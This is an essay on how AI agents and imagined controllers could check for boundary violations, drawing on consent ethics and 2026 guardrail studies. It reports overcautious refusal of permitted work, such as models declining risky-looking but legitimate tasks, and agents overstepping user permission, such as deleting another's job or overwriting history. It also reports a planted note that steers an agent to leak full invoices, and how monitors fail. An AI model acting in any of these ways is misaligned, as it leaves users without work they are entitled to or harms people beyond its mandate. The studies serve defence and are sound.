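Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. If it does, a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly an effect of the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that not every trip changes a conception, but they think the chance is high enough to matter.

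The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred is in a fatal accident at some point. Once the trip has changed the identities of a few hundred future drivers, it has probably caused some deaths and prevented others.

Someone who only adds up good and bad effects may have no reason to expect more of one than the other. But most people who believe in rights think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit or the reasons against merely allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, an average or high roll kills somebody, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. On the usual view of rights, nobody should roll them.

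Driving to the supermarket seems to be the same gamble on a larger scale. If a death caused counts three times as much as a life saved, a trip that causes a hundred deaths and prevents a hundred scores −200, and the benefit of buying groceries can't offset that. If the woman stays at home, she only allows harms to happen. The usual view therefore implies that she should do as little as possible for the rest of her life. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and use it as an argument against the view.

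The argument poses a difficulty for any boundary check meant to catch slow crossings. If the check's horizon is long enough, the chance of causing at least one violation approaches 100% for nearly every act, so the check no longer separates dangerous acts from harmless ones.

Even doing nothing may cross a boundary. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case in which an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Staying put seems to be a way of killing the person underneath. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but controllers could easily be in similar positions. If the valve is already open when an engineer switches the controller on, leaving it open hardly counts as staying uninvolved.

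MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to work on improving the very long-term future, so that an act's intended benefits are on the same scale as its unforeseen harms. They admit how demanding this is, since "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". A controller that followed this advice would score consequences over the longest possible time horizon.

*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* objects that this isn't an escape, because an act that makes a long future more likely also helps to cause all the harms in it. The essay also argues that an act that saves five lives for every death it causes is still permissible if a death counts three times as much as a life saved. Most people who believe in rights think it permissible to have children, although a child's descendants will do and suffer a great deal of harm, so they may not weight harm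 heavily enough for paralysis to follow. This may well be right about what they believe, but a controller that relied on it would have to estimate the ratio of benefits to harms across the whole future.

### Which distant effects count?

The philosopher James Lenman suggested that people should normally ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. If it means being certain, the rule permits reckless behaviour. If it means assigning a probability above a fixed threshold, the rule treats a button that might kill one person exactly like a button with the same chance of killing a million. If the threshold falls as the harm gets worse, the rule is compatible with weighing expected harm, the approach their argument started from.

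Unruh adds that one can foresee a harm without foreseeing its details. In her example, someone who knows that an unknown chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a strong reason not to spill it into a well, even if they can't predict when that will happen or what the poison will do. An agent following this version of foreseeability has to predict that some harm will come, but not who will suffer it. That makes the prediction easier, but it doesn't answer the paralysis argument, because the driver can also predict that some harm will come.

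Another reply is to exclude harms caused through someone else's free choice, as Justice Blackstone did with the squib. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator will choose how to use them and will buy from a competitor if the trader refuses. Excluding these harms also requires more prediction. Suppose solvent reaches the well only if a farmer decides to switch on a pump. To tell whether the farmer's choice excuses it, the controller has to predict the solvent's route as well as its arrival.

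Excluding long and tangled chains of causes has the same drawback, and MacAskill and Mogensen also give a counterexample to it. A stage magician shows the audience a box containing millions of mysterious mechanisms. Pressing the button on top sets them all off, and at the end a person in the front row dies. The box's complexity does not excuse pressing the button.

The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers limiting the ban to harms that a person intends or uses as a means. The woman buying milk intends no road deaths, so she may drive. This is the easiest of the replies to apply, because an agent has to know only its own aims and plans. But the factory's controller doesn't intend to poison anyone either, so the rule would let it open the valve. The post accepts that side effects can still make an act wrong if they outweigh its benefits, so somebody still has to predict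 and weigh them. It also suggests that people may feel strongly about harms they can see or touch and much less about distant ones, which would explain their intuitions without justifying them.

Unruh's reply is the most useful for a boundary check. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, she raises the risk to the drivers below. If she swaps a rock already there for an identical one, the new one will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, but she hasn't raised anybody's risk. Unruh thinks the trip to the supermarket is like the swap. For any person living two hundred years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so the reason against making it is weak.

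MacAskill and Mogensen had objected to a similar reply. Suppose a town buys an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone's chance of survival might improve, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that people should count each kind of harm separately. The ambulance raises the risk of being run over, even though it lowers the risk of dying for lack of treatment. A town could still buy an ordinary ambulance if it trained its drivers well enough to cancel out the extra accidents. Someone therefore has to decide which harms are of the same kind, and that decision determines which risks a controller may trade against each other.

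To use Unruh's test, the controller has to predict whether anyone's risk of each kind of harm is higher with the act than without it. For effects centuries away, it usually has no evidence in either direction, so it can treat the difference as zero without simulating anything. In the valve case, the act raises the family's risk from zero to 25%, so the crossing counts.

This keeps the forecast manageable, but how much it leaves out depends on what the controller knows. A controller with a poor model of the groundwater might find no evidence that anyone's risk had changed, so its designers would need something like the legal standard of what a careful operator would have found out. If the controller's model were much better than any person's, it might be able to tell that a particular traffic delay made a particular accident more likely, and it would then have to count that accident too.

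## Does asking for consent remove the need to forecast?

The factory's controller could ask the family whether they accept the risk instead of working out how much they should have to bear. If they agree to the 25% chance of solvent in the well, opening the valve is not a violation, even if the solvent arrives. The controller also no longer needs to quantify how bad that would be. The family knows whether they drink from the well every day or only water tomatoes with it and would be glad of the factory's money, and they can answer without explaining their reasons.

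According to *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, people have a "perimeter of rights" around their bodies, property and lives, and valid consent suspends it for a specific act.

### The surgeon and the single-celled organisms

Dalrymple's example of a permitted crossing is an operation to remove a tumour. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he pointed out that an "overzealous boundary-protector" would stop the surgeon's blade, and the patient could do nothing about it. Preventing this requires Critch's idea of boundary protocols, which are rules for how one party may open another's boundary. Dalrymple thought that Critch's full version, if it worked, would be strictly better than his own, but he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

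A machine guarding patients in an operating theatre would need more than the blade's position, because an attacker could make the same cut as a surgeon. It would need a record of what the patient agreed to and a way to check whether the operation under way matches it. It would also have to predict the blade's movement a second or two ahead, to stop it before it leaves the agreed area.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA with Bailey. Critch says this crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, provided that Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too. A decision rule gives the probabilities of a system's next inner state and action, based on its current inner state, action and sensory input.

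To apply this test beforehand, a checker would need a copy of Bailey's decision rule and a forecast of the signals that Alex's approach would send. It would then run the rule on those signals to see whether Bailey opens. This might be possible for a single cell, but a copy of a person's decision rule would be a model of their whole mind. A controller can instead ask the person, which gives it the rule's output without needing a copy of the rule. This is probably where consent saves the most work.

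The test also covers what happens after the opening. According to Critch, a decision rule describes a system well over a period only if the system's choices don't badly damage the rule. New DNA could change how Bailey behaves, so a checker meant to keep Bailey's rule working would have to predict what the DNA does.

Critch recommends the Belmont Report, a statement of American principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful non-human institution should treat people. Medical ethicists have studied consent in great detail, and many of the difficulties they face also apply to the valve.

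### Whose permission?

The controller can't ask the family about the valve until it has predicted the risk to their well. If its forecast covers only two days, it will miss that risk and won't identify anyone to ask.

Asking everyone within five kilometres for consent could avoid the need to predict the solvent's route. But if thirty households live there and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all thirty agree is only 21%. For a hundred households, it is 0.6%. A majority vote wouldn't solve this, since twenty-nine households can't give permission to pollute the thirtieth's well. Asking more people therefore reduces the need for some forecasting but blocks more harmless acts.

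The philosopher Onora O'Neill describes a similar limit in medicine in *Some limits of informed consent*. She argues that individual consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because a population shares one water supply and nobody can adjust its purity to each person's choice. Doctors also routinely record a patient's family history without asking the relatives. And some affected people can't consent at all, such as a baby who drinks from the family's well.

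AI agents can also act on the wrong person's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of computers. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had given permission to cancel a job, but this one could have belonged to somebody else.

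### What have they agreed to?

People consent to an act "under a certain description", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. O'Neill explains that someone may consent to one thing without consenting to what it causes, if they don't know about the connection. At Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right.

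Likewise, a family that agrees to "opening the valve" hasn't agreed to solvent in its water unless it knows that opening the valve can lead to that. If the controller has to tell the family, it must first find out whether opening the valve can have that effect.

Dougherty argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that the person asking must disclose an act's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. In one example, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs the form but is unwilling to become sterile, so his consent is invalid. If he would have had the operation anyway, his consent would be valid, though he could complain of negligence. So to tell whether an omission invalidates consent, a controller has to predict what the person would have decided with the missing information.

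The controller can't solve this by disclosing everything. O'Neill points out that any description can be made more specific, and that too much detail defeats the purpose by overwhelming people. Somebody has to choose which effects are likely or serious enough to mention, and that requires a little of the valuation that consent was supposed to remove.

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require much less of the person who answers, who needs to understand only that they are consenting, how to agree or refuse, and what the request is. But Dougherty notes that philosophers with such views still expect the person asking to take reasonable steps to disclose the risks. So the family can consent more easily, but the controller still has to forecast the risks.

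A more promising way to avoid forecasting is to ask people to accept an unknown. The controller could admit that it hasn't studied the ground and ask the family to accept whatever happens to the well. Dougherty says it seems possible to consent to a surprise, though he thinks consent fails if someone is in too poor a position to decide. Many people accept fairly vague consent. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, participants rated a donor's consent at 6.49 on a seven-point scale when she was given specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad, and 4.87 when she was given none. Still, a sensible family would probably ask for a survey of the ground before accepting an unknown risk to its drinking water.

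A person can clearly consent to something without making the limits of that consent clear. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines letting a friend stay in her summer home and asks whether the friend may bring a dog. Dougherty answers that the friend should go by the evidence of what the owner meant, including evidence that the friend has a duty to collect, perhaps just by asking. How much evidence the friend needs depends partly on what would happen if the friend misunderstood. A controller following this principle would need to roughly forecast the harm from a misunderstanding to know how carefully to check its permission. Woodard objects that the principle is extremely demanding to apply, and that the two sides will often disagree about what the evidence shows.

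Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when they tested their automated reviewer for Claude Code on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses they examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

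### Would they have agreed anyway?

In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty discusses Ana Margarita Martinez, who lived in Florida and thought she had married a fellow Cuban dissident. Then he appeared on television in Havana and revealed that he was a spy. She sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that she had never validly consented to sex with him. Her lawyer said that she "would not have given her consent, had she known".

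That test requires predicting a choice nobody made. Philosophers also disagree about which lies it should cover. *Not What I Agreed To* reports that many people think only serious deceptions, such as lying about one's identity, void consent, whereas Dougherty has argued that a lie about any deal-breaker does. On Dougherty's view, a controller would have to know each person's deal-breakers. If the family agreed to the valve only because they thought the factory was locally owned, a lie about its ownership would void their consent even if everything they heard about the solvent was true.

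Consent can also be invalid when nobody has lied. In another of Dougherty's examples, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people less concerned about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. The consent is invalid because the drug produced it. But an honest argument can change someone's answer too. The family might agree only because they learned that the batch is a badly needed medicine, and that would not be manipulation. The controller therefore has to judge how an influence worked as well as whether it changed the answer.

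Critch's framework can separate some of these cases. A sedative acts inside the body to change the patient's decision rule, while an argument arrives through the senses and the rule responds to it. But a lie also arrives through the senses, so the framework would treat it like an honest argument without a separate ban on lying.

Dougherty describes an approach that needs less prediction, in which consent is invalid if the person asking breaks a duty, such as the duty not to lie about key facts. A controller could check that it had met this duty by comparing its statements with its world model, without modelling the listener's mind. However, it could meet the duty and still choose whichever true statements it predicted would get a yes. It could also keep asking. If the family has a 5% chance of giving in each time, independently of earlier requests, a controller that asks every week has a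 93% chance of getting a yes within a year. A limit on how often it may ask would easily stop this, but selective honesty is harder to prevent. Dalrymple's suggested ban on communication by highly capable systems would prevent both, although somebody else would then have to do the asking.

### What consent saves

Although the controller still has to forecast, the people it asks for consent can help. The family may know about an old borehole that isn't on any map, or that a neighbour's pump draws water towards their well in dry summers. They also know whether they are about to move house, which no groundwater model includes. The controller has to predict where the solvent will go, but it can leave the family to work out how contaminated water would affect their lives.

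A refusal is especially easy to respect. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, points out that an objection counts even if the objector couldn't have given valid consent. If the family says no, the controller can keep the valve shut without checking whether they understood the groundwater. The controller has to check what the family was told and whether they were manipulated only if they say yes.

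If an act can be stopped, people can also consent to try it and judge it from experience instead of a forecast. O'Neill recommends giving patients easy access to more information and, where possible, the right to change their minds. A patient can stop chemotherapy halfway through, but can't reverse the removal of an appendix. The factory could run a noisy machine for one night and stop if the neighbours objected, without predicting how well they would sleep. This wouldn't work for the solvent, which would already be in the water by the time the family wanted to change its mind.

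Standing permissions make routine cases quick to check. If the neighbours agree to noise until ten at night, the controller only has to check the clock. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 AI agent systems in use and found that 16 let people set limits in advance, such as which folders an agent may open. A computer can check whether a file is in a permitted folder almost instantly and without ambiguity.

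This works because the permission names something the controller can observe directly. The controller can follow "you may make noise until ten" without a forecast, but would need the whole groundwater model to follow "you may do anything that won't affect our water". When a permission names only acts, the person giving it has to foresee what those acts could lead to, and people often permit too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it run almost any command. Wang and colleagues warn that such permissions tend to grow with each click on "always allow", and that no system they examined has a principled way to shrink them.

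### People who approve without reading

The alternative to a standing permission is an approval prompt, a message that asks the user to allow or refuse one action. Wang and colleagues found such prompts in 15 of the 21 systems. The prompts go to the agent's user, who isn't always the person the action affects, and many users don't read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

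Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making a case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the fall over a session is hard to explain except by people paying less attention. In August 2026, Anthropic announced it was making the reviewer the default on most of its individual and team plans, so Claude Code now asks for consent less often.

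Setting rules beforehand doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages. One group decided on each action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

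The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among people who set them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Some approvals may have been sincere, since a person can decide they want an airport lounge pass they never requested. Setting rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

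Approval prompts often leave out the information people need to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

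*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts would help people spot unsafe requests. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request seems wrong. Eighty volunteers judged requests like this, half of which were unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

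| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

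The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Across all four rows, people made better decisions when they had more information about an action's history and effects. However, they took about twice as long and still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In the invoice example, the best prompt states that the attachment was built from the full invoices and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. A monitor can write that by tracking where the data came from. The equivalent prompt for the valve would state that opening it may put solvent in the family's well within three days, and the controller would have to forecast the groundwater to write that.

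## What happens when AI agents are checked with and without forecasts?

AI agents that use computers already face choices like those of the imaginary factory controller. In 2026, several research groups measured how well different checks on these agents work. Some checks are reactive guardrails, which judge an action using only the action and the current state, while others are predictive guardrails, which forecast an action's effects before allowing it.

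*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two actions that a reactive guardrail would probably allow. Like opening the valve, both do their damage later. In the first, an agent deletes old log files. This looks like tidying up, but auditors can no longer find out what happened on the computer. In the second, an agent is setting up a project that needs a different version of Python, a programming language, so it changes the version the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but the computer's package manager and other important services depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system.

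### Permission that appears halfway through

Some violations that checks miss don't depend on what happens later. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones when appearances are misleading. They built 1,000 groups of four tasks. The tasks in a group provide the same tools and involve much the same steps, but one looks ordinary and is permitted, one looks risky but is permitted, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. If an agent completes the ordinary task but refuses the risky-looking one, it probably has the necessary skills and has misjudged what is permitted.

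In one group of tasks, the user always asks an agent to add a $50,000 invoice from the same supplier to a budget log. The tasks are permitted when the log is in an isolated test environment and forbidden when it is in the company's real financial system.

Yang and colleagues ran these tasks on 17 configurations: 14 models and three agent programs built around a model. The table shows six of the models.

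| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never did anything forbidden, but it would be little help to a user whose legitimate work sounds alarming. In 16 of the 17 configurations, when an agent got at least one of the two misleading tasks in a group wrong, it most often failed only the permitted one.

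An agent often can't tell from its instructions alone what is permitted. The instructions may not specify which file it will change, whose authorisation covers the change, or where the change will take effect. The agent finds out by opening files and reading what its tools return. In one risky-looking task, a user asks for a school bulletin celebrating a student's achievements but words the request like a break-in. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused without using any tools, so it never saw the evidence that would have shown whether the request was permitted.

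The invoice check depends on which ledger the agent is about to write to. A check at the start of the task might have to predict this, but a check just before the write can look it up. That fact is already settled by then, so the later check needs accurate information about the present but no forecast.

Adding another guard didn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues tried GuardAgent, which writes a small program from a set of safety rules and uses it to approve or block each tool call. With it, GPT-5.5 completed only 18.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, and there was little room to improve its safety on the forbidden ones. They had more success with a small model that reads what the agent has found out so far and rewrites the agent's reasoning just before its next action. GPT-5.5 then completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and was still safe on 99.5% of the routine-looking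 forbidden ones, but its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

Other violations come from forgetting. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that agents break safety constraints stated many turns earlier, even when nobody is attacking them. GPT-5.5's violation rate was 11.5%. A guard could prevent such violations by recording the constraints and checking each action against them. Like flow tracking, this requires memory but no forecast.

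### Asking for the whole future at once

A guard with a record of every instruction and information about every file would still allow the change of Python version if nobody had forbidden it. Chen and colleagues' SafePred uses a language model as a world model to try to prevent such mistakes. Before each action, the model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and its last few steps. It then makes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the whole task, such as whether it will create an obstacle that nobody can undo. Finally, it lists the rules that the action would break. If the resulting risk is too high, SafePred gives the agent an explanation and has it revise its plan.

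SafePred makes its long-term prediction in a single judgment instead of simulating each step in turn. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Errors build up when each predicted screen is based on the one before it, and a simulation of limited length won't cover every risk, because an attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a new one at any step. In terms of the risk formula, SafePred asks a language model to estimate the total directly instead of summing over courses of events. This saves a great deal of computation, but the estimate is only as good as the model's general knowledge of how such actions turn out.

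The SafePred paper tested its system on an agent that used GPT-4o, an older model. One set of 100 computer tasks included 44 that the paper classed as carrying long-term risks. In these tasks the agent could, for instance, make later problems harder to detect or leave a security hole that nobody would notice at first. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback.

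| Guard | Long-term risk: rules kept (of 44) | Long-term risk: tasks completed | Short-term risk: rules kept (of 56) | Short-term risk: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 46 | 12 |
| General safety warning | 44 | 1 | 51 | 15 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 | 52 | 21 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 55 | 24 |

SafePred completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, not the 35% that Chen and colleagues report. The 35% is its rate across all 100 tasks, and 24 of the 35 tasks it completed were short-term.

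On the long-term tasks, the predictive guardrail, SafePred, prevented every violation, while the reactive one, HarmonyGuard, prevented no more than having no guard. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's long-term prediction, the agent kept the rules in about 93% of these tasks, as it had with no guard. But the difference between that and full compliance is only three tasks. A general warning also prevented every violation, though the agent then finished only one task. SafePred also beat HarmonyGuard by three tasks where the risk was immediate, so its advantage may not come entirely from predicting further ahead.

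These tasks are also a weak test of delayed harm. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, but nobody checked for later consequences, such as an audit failing a month afterward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly lack delayed and cumulative harms. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares several collections of recorded agent runs and finds averages of between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per run. In runs that short, an early action has little chance to cause trouble much later.

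SafePred's forecasts raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). HarmonyGuard used about 159,000. Both guards made the agent take roughly three times as long as it did alone, so most of the delay seems to come from consulting another model at every step, whether or not that model forecasts.

### The same guard with and without its forecast

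SafePred and HarmonyGuard differ in more than forecasting, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, made a closer comparison by removing the forecast from a single guard. Their guard writes a summary of where the agent's work seems to be heading, then judges the next step using both the summary and the record so far. In their example, an agent has set up a graphics program that works with one version of the graphics driver, and for a later task it plans to install a newer driver, which would break the earlier setup. To catch this, the guard has to use the record of the first task and predict the effect of the second.

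One version of the guard was trained to forecast and another only to judge. The failure rates below are the share of runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Version of the guard | Average failure rate | Harmless tasks completed on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, then judges | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained to forecast, but judges without one | 12.3% | 55.7% |
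| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Receives a summary of what really happened next | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Forecasting roughly halved the failures and allowed more harmless work. This is probably the best evidence that forecasts help a guard. The second version may have failed in some cases because it lost a summary it had learned to rely on, but the third version never had a summary and did even worse.

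In the last row, the guard had a perfect forecast of how the run would continue, which no real guard can have, yet 5.2% of runs still failed. Better forecasts alone could therefore have removed only about a quarter of the remaining failures. The guard also had to judge the forecast events correctly, which here included recognising when one was a violation.

### A forecast in 25 milliseconds

A language model that writes out its predictions is slow, and an agent may take dozens of actions in one task. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's work as a list of numbers. The list's length is fixed, so checks don't get slower as the task goes on.

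When the agent proposes an action, DreamGuard predicts what the summary will be afterwards and computes two scores from that prediction. The first estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the second whether the work is drifting towards a hazard, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. DreamGuard smooths the second score over several steps so that weak signs of danger can add up. If the scores exceed limits that Lin and colleagues set using safe runs, DreamGuard pauses or blocks the action.

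DreamGuard predicts only one step ahead, but its training gives the second score a longer reach. For a step that comes $n$ steps before the first hazard, the network learns to give a score of

$$e^{-(n-1)/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the warning fades with distance. With $\rho = 3$, the target is 1 for the step just before the hazard, about 0.51 for a step three before it, and about 0.26 for a step five before it. Steps beyond a chosen distance get a target of zero. The network therefore learns which situations tend to come before trouble without simulating the trouble each time. Like a safe set, this moves much of the forecasting into advance work, but DreamGuard learns from examples instead of a model that anyone could prove correct.

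Each check took about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check in the same tests. Over a task with 50 actions, that would add up to just over a second of checking, compared with about 6 to 16 minutes for SafePred.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and tested it on different runs from the same benchmark. They then tested it with the same limits on three other benchmarks, which mainly contain immediate hazards.

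| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs interrupted | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

SafePred did much worse in this comparison than in Chen and colleagues' own tests. This may be partly because the comparison measures only whether a guard raises an alarm, whereas they designed SafePred to help an agent find a safer action.

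DreamGuard's best results come from the benchmark it trained on, and judging by the percentages, that test probably had only about 27 unsafe runs. Its false alarms on other benchmarks would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where most tasks are harmless. If an agent did 1,000 tasks and 10 were unsafe, DreamGuard at its AgentDojo rates would catch about 8 of the unsafe tasks and interrupt 291 of the safe ones.

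It also gave less advance warning on unfamiliar material. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in 34.8% on ASSE-Security. A guard that waits for the hazardous action can still block it if the guard recognises it, but this helps little if an earlier step that nobody labelled as a hazard has already done something irreversible.

When Lin and colleagues removed next-state prediction from DreamGuard, the share of unsafe ASSE-Security runs it caught fell only slightly, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the share of safe runs it interrupted rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In that test, even a one-step forecast was useful, mainly because it reduced false alarms.

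In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9% while the agent scored 90.4% for useful work. That was the highest safety rate of the guards tested, but it is too low for anything as serious as drinking water. DreamGuard also produces scores instead of a description of what will happen, so if the factory used it, the controller would have a danger score for the valve but couldn't tell the family what would happen when asking for their consent.

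### When the agent has to obey the forecast

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts. They gave four models the same tasks under three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without an added forecast. In the second, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guard predicted the effects of proposed actions and blocked those it judged too risky, so the agent had to propose something else.

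Some of the tasks were digital office work. The safety score for those tasks measures how well an agent stays within the tools, files and information flows it is allowed to use, so it is close to a measure of boundary violations. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, binding forecast | Completion, no forecast | Completion, binding forecast |
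|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts made all four models safer on this work, by about 3 to 10 points, although GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra also got less done. The paper's sceptical title makes more sense in light of the other set of tasks, in which a simulated robot did household chores. Binding forecasts raised the share of these tasks that Gemini finished with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and by a point or two for the others.

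Binding forecasts also greatly increased token use. The average office task used about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with binding ones, or 6.3 times as many. The household tasks used 3.2 times as many. Each forecast requires the forecaster to reread the task's history and the rules, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal that needs its own forecast. SafePred had used less than twice as many tokens as an unguarded agent in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the increase depends heavily on the task and on how the guard works, and these figures don't establish the minimum number of tokens a forecast needs.

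Agents made poor use of optional forecasts. On office work, they asked for at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of tasks, and on household tasks GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for one. After receiving a forecast for office work, the agents changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. Qwen became less safe with optional forecasts, whether they came from Qwen itself, Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

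Agents sometimes used forecasts mainly as reassurance. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecaster found no risk, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. An incorrect all-clear can be worse than no forecast if it stops an agent from checking further.

### How far ahead can a language model see?

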